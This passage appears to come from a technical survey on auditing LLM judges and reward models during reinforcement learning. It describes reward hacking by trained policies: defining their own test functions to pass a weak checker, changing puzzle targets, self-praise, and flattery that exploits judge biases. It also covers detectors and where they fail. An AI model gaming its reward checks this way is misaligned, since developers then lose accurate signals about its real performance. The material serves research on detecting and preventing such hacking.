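Every test so far depends on somebody suspecting a fault. Another approach is to score many answers and work out what the high-scoring ones have in common. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label a collection of 160,800 pairs of chatbot dialogues for 19 features. Two were targets that the reward model was supposed to value, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were "spoilers" that it might have learned by accident. A regression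 then estimates how much each feature adds to the score:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_i$ allows for differences between prompts, and $\beta_\tau$ is the feature's *imprint*. In the reward model that they studied, harmlessness had an imprint of 2.09 points and eloquence one of 0.81, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. An eloquent answer could thus make up for part of a loss in harmlessness.

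The imprint needs no human preferences, so a developer can calculate it for an unseen task, but it is only a correlation. If eloquent answers also tend to be more accurate and accuracy is not on the list, any reward for accuracy will look like a reward for eloquence. Revel and colleagues' second measure does need human labels. The reward model preferred the answer that people had rejected in 26% of pairs. On the pairs where it disagreed with people both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time. The people may have made mistakes on those pairs, or the two models may share a bias, and the data do not show which.

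Newer methods search for biases instead of checking a fixed list, and test them with experiments instead of relying on correlation. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), a language model looks at answers with their scores and suggests features that might explain the scores. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average but a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising suggestions, varies them and tests the new versions.

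The search found 17 candidate biases in Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, and 10 held up on new prompts. The reward model often preferred text with three spaces between words, a bias few people would think to test for. When users asked about events that never happened, adding specific false details to the response also raised its score by 2.52 points on average, although the reference judge preferred those versions only 15.6% of the time.

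Wang and colleagues also found that the model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. Published results for the same reward model may not apply to a new task, so a developer has to run the search on prompts from that task. The method will also miss any bias that the reference judge shares.

Others have tried variations on this approach. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, extract features from numerical representations of more than 27,000 pairs of answers instead of asking a model for suggestions. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to find unknown biases and builds a harder benchmark from them, and even strong judges often err on it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a suspected bias only if an edit confirms it and the reward model disagrees with a human preference, so it needs some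 human labels.

An audit should test separately for known biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, and that some also favoured the style of particular models. The starting model is another clue to how a reward model may be biased. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced differences in the values of ten reward models to the language models they were built from.

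Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to describe a reward model's overall preferences in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. They trained a model to write rubrics and rewarded it when a judge that followed the rubric made the same choices as the reward model. For a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences, one of the best rubrics favored a confident tone, acceptance of the user's premise, and concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. Another reward model, for web pages, preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

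A rubric like this is easy to read, and a developer can compare it with what the task requires. But the rubrics for the first reward model matched its choices on only about 76% of new pairs, so they don't explain the rest of its choices.

### Nine judges, about two votes

When there are no labels, the majority vote of several models is more reliable if their errors are independent. Nine judges that are each right two-thirds of the time would then almost never all be wrong on the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the errors of nine models from seven families were. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people.

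The number of effective votes among $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. However many similar judges join the panel, the number cannot exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. Two other datasets of this kind gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a sample from RewardBench gave 1.99.

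Unanimity among AI judges is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Using one judge per model family did not help, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs had judges from different companies. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict made their errors more alike.

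Some of this correlation may come from the items. Kohli chose many of them because people disagreed about them, and the models may share a reasonable minority reading of such items. But the RewardBench sample, which has definite answers, gave a similar result. By the same calculation, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sentence datasets.

Kohli stresses that the best single judge matched or beat the panel. On the first dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best judge 71.8%. On another, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%. But a developer with an unseen task does not know which judge is best, and the average judge on the first dataset was right only 67.5% of the time. A small panel is therefore a sensible precaution, and five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine.

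### A worked audit for ferry notices

A hypothetical ferry company wants to train a model to turn its operations log into short notices for passengers. The judge is a general model that reads the log and a notice, then scores the notice from 1 to 10. Nobody has rated such notices before.

The developers take 40 logs and write a correct notice for each. They make five worse versions of each notice and count how often the judge prefers a worse version to the correct one. A tie counts as half an error.

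| Change to the correct notice | Errors in 40 pairs | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a cancelled sailing | 4 | 0.10 |
| Gives a wrong departure time | 3 | 0.08 |
| Invents a reason for the delay | 14 | 0.35 |
| Adds true but useless details | 18 | 0.45 |
| Contains only a polite greeting | 0 | 0.00 |

The overall selection error is 39/200, or about 0.20, but the judge rarely detects two of the faults. Both make a notice longer, so a policy could easily learn them. The developers instruct the judge to check every statement against the log and to deduct points for anything passengers do not need. Because they fitted these instructions to the old logs, they repeat the test on 40 new ones. The error rates for the two faults fall to 0.10 and 0.15.

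This step can miss faults that nobody planted, such as wording that sends passengers to the wrong pier. It also compares each flawed notice only with a perfect one. Early in training, most groups will contain only flawed notices, and the developers have not tested whether the judge ranks these sensibly against each other.

Next, the untrained policy writes eight notices for each of 100 logs. In 45 groups the judge gives all eight the same score, so those groups would provide no training signal. Scoring accuracy, completeness and brevity separately reduces the number of tied groups to 12. This count applies only to the initial policy and may rise again once most notices are good.

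For the equivalence test, the developers change "14:05" to "2.05 pm", reorder the sailings and add line breaks. The judge often deducts a point for the 12-hour clock, so they specify one time format in the policy's prompt. They also add typos to the logs and formatting to the notices, measure the judge's confidence on 155 pairs for each change, and find no significant drop. A judge that consistently overlooks a fault would still pass both tests. Also, 155 pairs are too few to detect very small effects reliably.

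The judge then scores 300 blank or superficial notices and gives none of them more than 2 points. With no failures in 300 attempts, the true failure rate for notices of this kind is probably below 1%. The policy could still exploit the judge, because it may write 100,000 notices during training and has to produce only one kind of text that the judge overrates.

A search for favoured features shows that adding an apology to a notice raises its score by 0.7 points on average, an effect the developers had not considered. Whether this is a bias depends on how the company wants its notices to sound, so a second model cannot settle the question. The search can also miss features that the policy has not yet produced or that both models favour.

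Finally, a judge from another company scores the same pairs and agrees with the first on 92% of them. This does not show that 92% of the verdicts are right, because the two judges may share many errors. The other 8% are more useful, because at least one judge must be wrong about each pair unless its two notices are equally good.

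## Audits while training runs

The developers in the ferry example tested their judge on notices written before training. Training then changes the notices and favours whatever the judge overrates, so the judge's accuracy can fall even if the judge stays the same. Kenton and colleagues used this decline to measure reward hacking in the debate experiments. They tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for guessing).

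*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives an example from virtual try-on, in which a model shows a person wearing a new garment. The judge marked 11% of rubric items as failed in the first five steps, 3% at step 40 and 19% by the end of the run. The failure rate alone can't show whether the images or the judge's standards had changed, but the early rate was a poor guide to later ones.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's average reward stayed close to the policy's true accuracy, 0.04 to 0.06 below it, for all 100 training steps. But 100 steps may be too few for a policy to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. The policies that exploited Liu and colleagues' reference model improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply, so checks have to continue for the whole run.

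The result of an audit also depends on which outputs a developer checks. In Wang's experiments, the policy's sampled answers to training problems became more accurate in 11 of 12 pairings, but its answers to new problems did not measurably improve when it always chose the most likely next token. In the two pairings that Wang examined more closely, the policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more often. With two of the weaker judges, the smaller policy's accuracy on new problems fell to 9% and 2% by step 150.

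### What the training log cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a training log does not, in general, contain enough information to find the judge's mistakes, even though it contains every prompt, output and verdict. Suppose the ferry judge accepts notices that send passengers to the East Pier. The log contains the same notices and the same high scores whether or not that is the right pier, because the judge gives the same verdicts in both cases and training follows them. No program that reads only the log can therefore determine whether the judge was wrong.

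A remedy chosen from the log isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Reducing the number of East Pier notices would remove errors in one case and correct notices in the other. The proof assumes that the judge never rejects a correct output, and it covers every possible truth, however unlikely. It therefore rules out only a guarantee, and a log can still contain useful warning signs when hacks follow a recognisable pattern.

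Outside verdicts on some outputs can help when the checker used in training is flawed. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. In other runs, they looked up the true verdicts for a random quarter of the accepted answers and used these verdicts to make false positives less likely, while trying not to slow the rise in accepted answers. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%.

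### Where a strong check is worth most

That result depends on how training uses the extra verdicts. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried an adapted version of the method on another task, because the original made the policy collapse within one step. Hacking rose to 64.8% of outputs. Their own method starts from how GRPO rewards an undetected hack, meaning an output that passes a weaker check but would fail a stronger one.

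Suppose $k$ of the $K$ answers in a group pass the cheap check and the rest get the ordinary reward for failing. The advantage of each passing answer is

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

For a group of 16 with a single pass, this is $\sqrt{15 \times 15/16} = 3.75$. With 12 passes it is $\sqrt{15 \times 4/(16 \times 12)} = 0.56$. (These values are slightly lower than the earlier GRPO formula would give because Li and colleagues divide by $K-1$ in the standard deviation.) Training reinforces a lone pass strongly because it is far above the group's average, but 12 passes raise that average, so training reinforces each one only slightly.

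If all the passes are hacks, one strong check in the first group corrects an advantage of 3.75, while each of the 12 checks in the second group corrects 0.56. Li and colleagues therefore start with the groups that have the fewest passes and check every passing answer in each group until the budget runs out. They prove that this order is the best of its kind for a single update, provided a check is never worth more in a group with more passes.

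The reward for a caught hack matters too. Let $a$ be the reward for passing and $b$ the reward for failing. The obvious choice is to give a caught hack $b$, like any other failure. Li and colleagues instead use a *reflected penalty* of $2b-a$, which lies as far below $b$ as $a$ lies above it. In their programming task, $a = 3.5$ and $b = 0.5$, so the penalty is −2.5. In a group with four hacks and 12 ordinary failures, the advantages are:

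| Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With the middle option, the group has no effect on training, so nothing counteracts the hacks that went unchecked in other groups. The reflected penalty pushes the policy away from hacking exactly as hard as the uncaught hacks would have pushed it towards hacking.

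### Results with a limited budget

Li and colleagues tested this on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website. An answer could pass the weak check by defining its own test function, which the checker would run. The strong check was the problem's real test suite. They started from a version of Qwen3-4B that already hacked in about a quarter of its outputs and trained it for 40 more steps. The table shows how often it hacked in the last ten steps, with the range over three runs for every row but the first.

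| Passing answers checked | Reward for a caught hack | Outputs that hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A third, chosen individually at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
| A third, in randomly chosen groups | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third, in the groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2% |
| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% |
| All | −2.5 | 0.0% |

Random checks barely reduced hacking, but checking the same share of answers in the right groups nearly eliminated it. The targeted method also needed about half as many checks as choosing groups at random, because the budget is a fraction of the passing answers and fewer answers passed once hacking stopped. Even checking every passing answer did not reliably prevent hacking when a caught hack received only the reward for a failed answer. One reason is that some correct answers also defined their own tests, so rewarding them reinforced that behavior.

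The second task was a set of arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by changing the target number. The targeted method used 1,403 strong checks in one run, compared with 5,089 for a full audit. Accuracy on new puzzles differed by about two points or less in each of three pairs of runs. On the programming task, ending the hacking did not measurably change how many new problems the policy solved.

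A more conventional design checks answers at random and enlarges each penalty to make up for the hacks it misses. On the puzzles, $a$ was 1.2, the reflected penalty was −0.8 and the design checked 28% of passing answers, so a caught hack received $1.2 - 2.0/0.28 = -5.94$. The average reward is then the same as in a full audit. This design also suppressed hacking, but the policies' solve rate on new puzzles was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than with the targeted method. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the randomness of the updates, since a few answers receive large penalties while similar ones receive none.

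The targeted method needs a minimum budget to work. On the programming task, checking 20% of passing answers reduced hacking to below 0.3%, but checking 10% left it at 40% to 45%. Starting early also seems to matter. When Li and colleagues began auditing from step 120 of an unaudited run instead of step 80, the 20% budget left hacking at 31%. By step 120, many hacks may have been in groups with many passing answers, which the method checks last.

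The method also depends on a reliable strong check. In both tasks the check was an exact program, and Li and colleagues did not test an imperfect one. They warn that if the strong check had blind spots, training would push the policy towards those blind spots. For open-ended text, the strong check would usually be a larger model, which may approve the same hacks as the training judge. This happened with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges.

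If the second judge is no better than the first, it can catch only the errors that the two do not share, and Kohli's results suggest there may be few of these. The reflected penalty also adds a risk, because a good answer that the second judge wrongly rejects gets a lower reward than an ordinary failure.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also let the reward model indicate where it needs help. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a fast reward model on 6,766 pairs of answers with human preferences. For each new pair, it estimates which answer is better and by how much, along with its uncertainty:

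$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that represents the pair, $\Sigma$ is large in directions where the training data were sparse, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. The value of $u$ is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and higher for unfamiliar pairs. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers and serves as a zero-shot judge. With a threshold of 1.3, this happens when $\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi$ is above 0.69.

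By design, the measure leaves out close calls between familiar answers. People may disagree about those, so a stronger judge would not settle them. The measure does include unfamiliar pairs, which a model with broader knowledge may well judge correctly.

Xu and colleagues compared this routing with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. They tested both methods on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test in which the style of the answers can mislead a reward model.

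| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

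On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs gave most of the gain from sending all of them. On RM-Bench, sending a similar share fell six points short of sending all of them, so the reward model was also wrong about many pairs for which its uncertainty was low.

The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues trained a policy. The policy won 24.5% of comparisons on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard before training and 28.1% after training with the fast reward model alone. It won 29.8% when they sent the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when they sent a similar share at random. These differences may be partly noise, since sending 6.4% of pairs at random gave only 26.5%, and using a better judge on a few pairs should not make a policy worse.

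Routing misses the reward model's errors on pairs that resemble its training data. If the human-labelled pairs favoured long answers, a policy could write longer and longer ones without raising $u$ much at first. The formula also needs a reward model with known training data, so it does not work for a prompted judge. On an unseen task, most pairs may differ from the training data, and routing would then send nearly all of them to the expensive judge and save almost nothing.

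Without a stronger judge, routing cannot correct anything. The uncertainty score could still help a developer choose which outputs people should read.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric. The policy first answers 300 prompts ten times each with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how likely it would have been to write those answers with the rubric and without it:

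$$\Delta = \frac{1}{3000}\sum_{i,j}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\big]$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the $j$-th answer to prompt $i$, and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the difference is −0.3, and each token is typically about 0.74 times as likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. If the policy learns tricks that only raise the judge's score, the answers it writes without the rubric stop becoming more like those it writes with it, and $\Delta$ levels off or falls.

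In the four runs that compared weak and strong judges, $\Delta$ correlated with the three-model panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off will usually correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's own score peaked at or near the end.

A developer can use this for early stopping by keeping the version of the policy from the step where $\Delta$ was highest. In tests with the weak medical judge and policies of three sizes, the version chosen this way had a panel score at most 0.13% lower than the best possible step. Choosing the step with the highest training reward gave a score 0.45% to 1.81% lower. The developer has to train past the peak to recognise it, so the main benefit is keeping a good version of the policy rather than reducing computing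 time.

The signal depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with weak judges. In medicine, the panel scored answers written with the rubric at 0.75 to 0.83 throughout training, at least 0.45 higher than the policy's ordinary answers ever scored. They also ruled out answer length as the explanation, because answers lengthened most in the runs where $\Delta$ stalled.

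It also assumes that the rubric is complete. With the strong medical judge, $\Delta$ kept rising to the end of training, although the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without a rubric. A developer relying on $\Delta$ would have had reason to continue. Using $\Delta$ doesn't require a stronger judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues needed one to show that it works. On a task where no such judge exists, a developer cannot confirm that $\Delta$ peaks at the right point.

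### Planted biases and a detector that reads outputs

Another way to detect hacking is to look for a suspicious change in the outputs. Testing such detectors requires training runs in which the start of the hacking is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. One judge scores each output by a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the output contains a planted feature. They count hacking as having started when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature have both passed their thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common starting step.

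They trained Qwen3-4B with four planted features on two kinds of task:

| Feature that earns the bonus | Hacking begins, instruction following | Hacking begins, health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Warm, polite phrases | Never | Step 68 |
| A fixed three-part format | Step 301 | Never |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |

An audit at step 400 would have found little sign of the self-praise that later dominated the outputs. The policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that phrases associated with correct answers spread along with those answers. Self-praise started late but still hurt performance on health questions, where the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1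 after training with the self-praise bonus.

Wang, Hao and colleagues use a language model as their detector, with tools for reading and analysing the training outputs. It has access to the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares outputs from early and late in the run, looks for a pattern that has become common, and narrows down when the pattern started to spread. They compared the detector with Claude Code, a general programming agent, and with simpler monitors that read three examples from each of 16 steps and judge each step separately.

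| Detector | Runs detected | Total error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised detector, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| Claude Code, three Claude models | 6 of 6 each | 269–420 |
| Simple monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 |
| Simple monitor that also sees rewards | 3 of 6 | 300 |

The errors for the simple monitors cover only the three runs they detected. The specialised detector was off by an average of 20 steps and cost about five cents per run. It did better than Claude Code with the same model, so the search procedure helped. The simple monitors probably did poorly because a polite closing sentence looks harmless in a single answer and suspicious only when nearly every answer has one.

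The detector often flagged hacking at about the right time but misidentified the feature behind it. When the planted feature was warm phrases, it was only seven steps late but described the problem as padding with comments about the answer. A developer who relied on that description might fix the wrong part of the judge. All six runs contained hacking, so the results do not show how often the detector would raise a false alarm during healthy training.

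Wang, Hao and colleagues applied the detector to completed training runs, where it could compare the beginning with the end. During training, a developer would have to run it repeatedly, and a new pattern would be harder to recognise before it had spread. The planted features are also easy to notice once someone compares enough outputs.

This detector can work without a stronger judge or correct answers because a language model can already recognize pointless self-praise to some extent. That ability comes from outside the training log, so the result does not contradict Moya and colleagues' proof. The ability is much less useful against a policy that learns to make fluent false claims about medicine, because the detector would have to identify the claims as false.

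## Checking a judge against a small human sample

A doctor can tell when a fluent medical answer is false, but cannot read 10,000 of them. If the doctor checks a random sample of 300, comparing the doctor's verdicts with the judge's shows how far a developer can trust the judge on the rest. Methods for doing this assume that the human verdicts are correct.

### Agreement between a judge and people

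Suppose a judge passes 60% of a policy's 10,000 answers, and people check 300 of them chosen at random:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say good | 131 | 25 | 156 |
| People say bad | 49 | 95 | 144 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

The judge passes 34% of the bad answers and fails 16% of the good ones, much like the AI verifier on MATH-500. *Percent agreement* is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the human one, here 226 of 300, or 75%. It makes a judge look better than it is when most answers deserve the same verdict. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time.

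*Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans kept their pass rates but gave verdicts independently. In the example, $c = 0.52 \times 0.60 + 0.48 \times 0.40 = 0.504$, so $\kappa$ is 0.50, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

Whether 0.50 is good depends on the task. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators also disagree with the majority vote, so even a person would not get a perfect score. Judges are therefore usually measured against how well people agree with one another.

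*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to classify whether chatbots kept, softened, dropped or replaced a claim when a user challenged it. The kappa between judge and expert was 0.52 on 320 responses, compared with 0.54 between two experts on 100 of them. By this measure the judge is about as good as a second expert, but with only 100 responses, the margin of error on the human figure is roughly 0.13 either way. Where the two experts agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into two raised this to 85.2%, so the judge could tell whether a chatbot had backed down but not by how much.

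*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with human labels 85% of the time can still put a policy's pass rate 15 points too high or too low if its errors all go in the same direction. Without further information about those errors, we can be sure that such a judge ranks two policies correctly only if their pass rates differ by more than 30 points.

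### Correcting a pass rate

If the errors have a known direction, a developer can undo them. The theory of random errors gave the average verdict as $m = p + Js$, where $p$ is the false-positive rate, $s$ the true share of good answers and $J = 1 - p - q$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{m - p}{1 - p - q}$$

With the judge above, an observed pass rate of 60% means a true pass rate of $(0.60 - 0.34)/(1 - 0.34 - 0.16) = 0.52$. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

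The raw pass rate is too high for weak policies and too low for strong ones. For this judge, the two errors cancel when the true pass rate is 68%. The raw rate also understates improvements, so a policy whose true pass rate rises from 52% to 72% appears to rise only from 60% to 70%.

The correction has a cost. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, for $n$ judged outputs and a human sample with $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones:

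$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-s)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{m_0} + s^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m_1}\right]$$

Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term, which is already negligible in the example. The 95% interval there is 52% plus or minus 9.7 points. Ignoring the judge and counting the 156 good answers out of 300 gives 52% plus or minus 5.7 points, so the developer would have had a more precise estimate without the other 9,700 verdicts.

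Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, its accuracy must exceed about 85%, and the policy's true pass rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. At 90% accuracy, the correction is better for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes reached the range where the correction does better, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did.

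### Error rates from another task

Error rates measured on one task may be wrong for another. Suppose the judge above moves to a task where it passes 50% of bad answers instead of 34%. If it passes 60% of all answers there, only 29% are good, but the old error rates would give an estimate of 52%. The judge's verdicts alone would not reveal the mistake. Changes of this size are plausible even within a subject, since Gupta and Joshi report that general models lose about 20 points of accuracy as verifiers on hard items.

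In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured $J$ for two judges on two small models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam.

| Judge | Subject | $J$ on Gemma 3's answers | $J$ on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

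Both judges were far worse at biology, and there they were far worse on one model's answers than on the other's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the Gemma 4 judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that false deficit to 21.8 points (95% interval 11.7 to 34.1), because dividing by a small $J$ magnified the effect of the judge's different error rates on the two models.

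For this purpose, a policy before training and the same policy after 500 steps are two different models. The judge's error rates measured on the first may not apply to the second, and if the policy has learned to fool the judge, a correction based on the earlier rates will miss it. A developer who wants to know whether training helped needs new human labels on the later policy's outputs.

Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes judge-based results report both error rates and $J$ for each model, with intervals, and state which outputs the human labels came from. If $J$ is low or differs between the models, they should make a weaker claim, because switching formulas will not fix the comparison. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs, which helps if a judge is reliable on some kinds of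 answer and poor on others.

### Prediction-powered inference

There is a way to use the same 300 labels that does not divide by $J$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average over all the outputs and subtract its average error on the labelled ones:

$$\hat s_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

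Here $f$ is the judge's verdict, $y$ the human verdict, $N$ the number of outputs that only the judge has scored, and $n$ the number that people have also checked. In the example, the judge passes 60% of all outputs. In the sample, the judge passes 180 answers and people pass 156, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high and the corrected estimate is 52%. The method works equally well for scores from 1 to 10 and needs no assumption about why the judge errs.

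The method requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the same collection, and the labels must play no part in building the judge. If developers rewrite the judge's instructions until it agrees with their 300 labels, its average error will be smaller on those outputs than on the rest. They can set some labels aside for tuning, or use *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a variant for when the same few labels must both train and correct the predictor.

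A poor judge can still make the interval wider than human labels alone would. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, remove this risk by choosing how much weight $\lambda$ to give the judge:

$$\hat s_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

The estimate starts from the human average $\bar y$. If the judge passes a larger share of the whole collection than of the labelled sample, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the formula raises the estimate. A useless judge gets a weight of zero. In the example, the best weight is about one half.

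| Method, with the same 300 human labels | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 60% | ±1.0 |
| Human labels only | 52% | ±5.7 |
| Error-rate correction | 52% | ±9.7 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 52% | ±5.6 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 52% | ±4.9 |

The raw pass rate has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain the true rate. Of the two corrections, the prediction-powered estimate has the narrower interval, and this is not specific to the example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples it always has a lower variance than the error-rate correction.

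Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in simulations that the error-rate correction has one advantage: it can still use old labels after the policy improves, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the policy improves from 52% to 80% and the judge now passes 74%. Subtracting the judge's old 8-point overestimate gives 66%, although the judge now underestimates by 6 points. The error-rate formula gives the correct 80%. Once reward hacking begins, both methods give wrong answers from old labels.

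### What a judge adds to the sample

The benefit of the best-weighted estimate depends on a single number, the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, $n$ human labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

| Correlation | Gain | What 300 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 588 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 833 |
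| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1,579 |

The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.51, so its 10,000 verdicts are worth about 100 extra human labels. A judge that erred only 5% of the time in each direction would have a correlation of 0.90.

In a paper subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", Dorner and colleagues prove that such gains cannot be achieved where developers would want them most. The result applies to pass-or-fail verdicts, a random human sample and an estimate without systematic bias. It depends crucially on the assumption that the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the gain is at most a factor of two.

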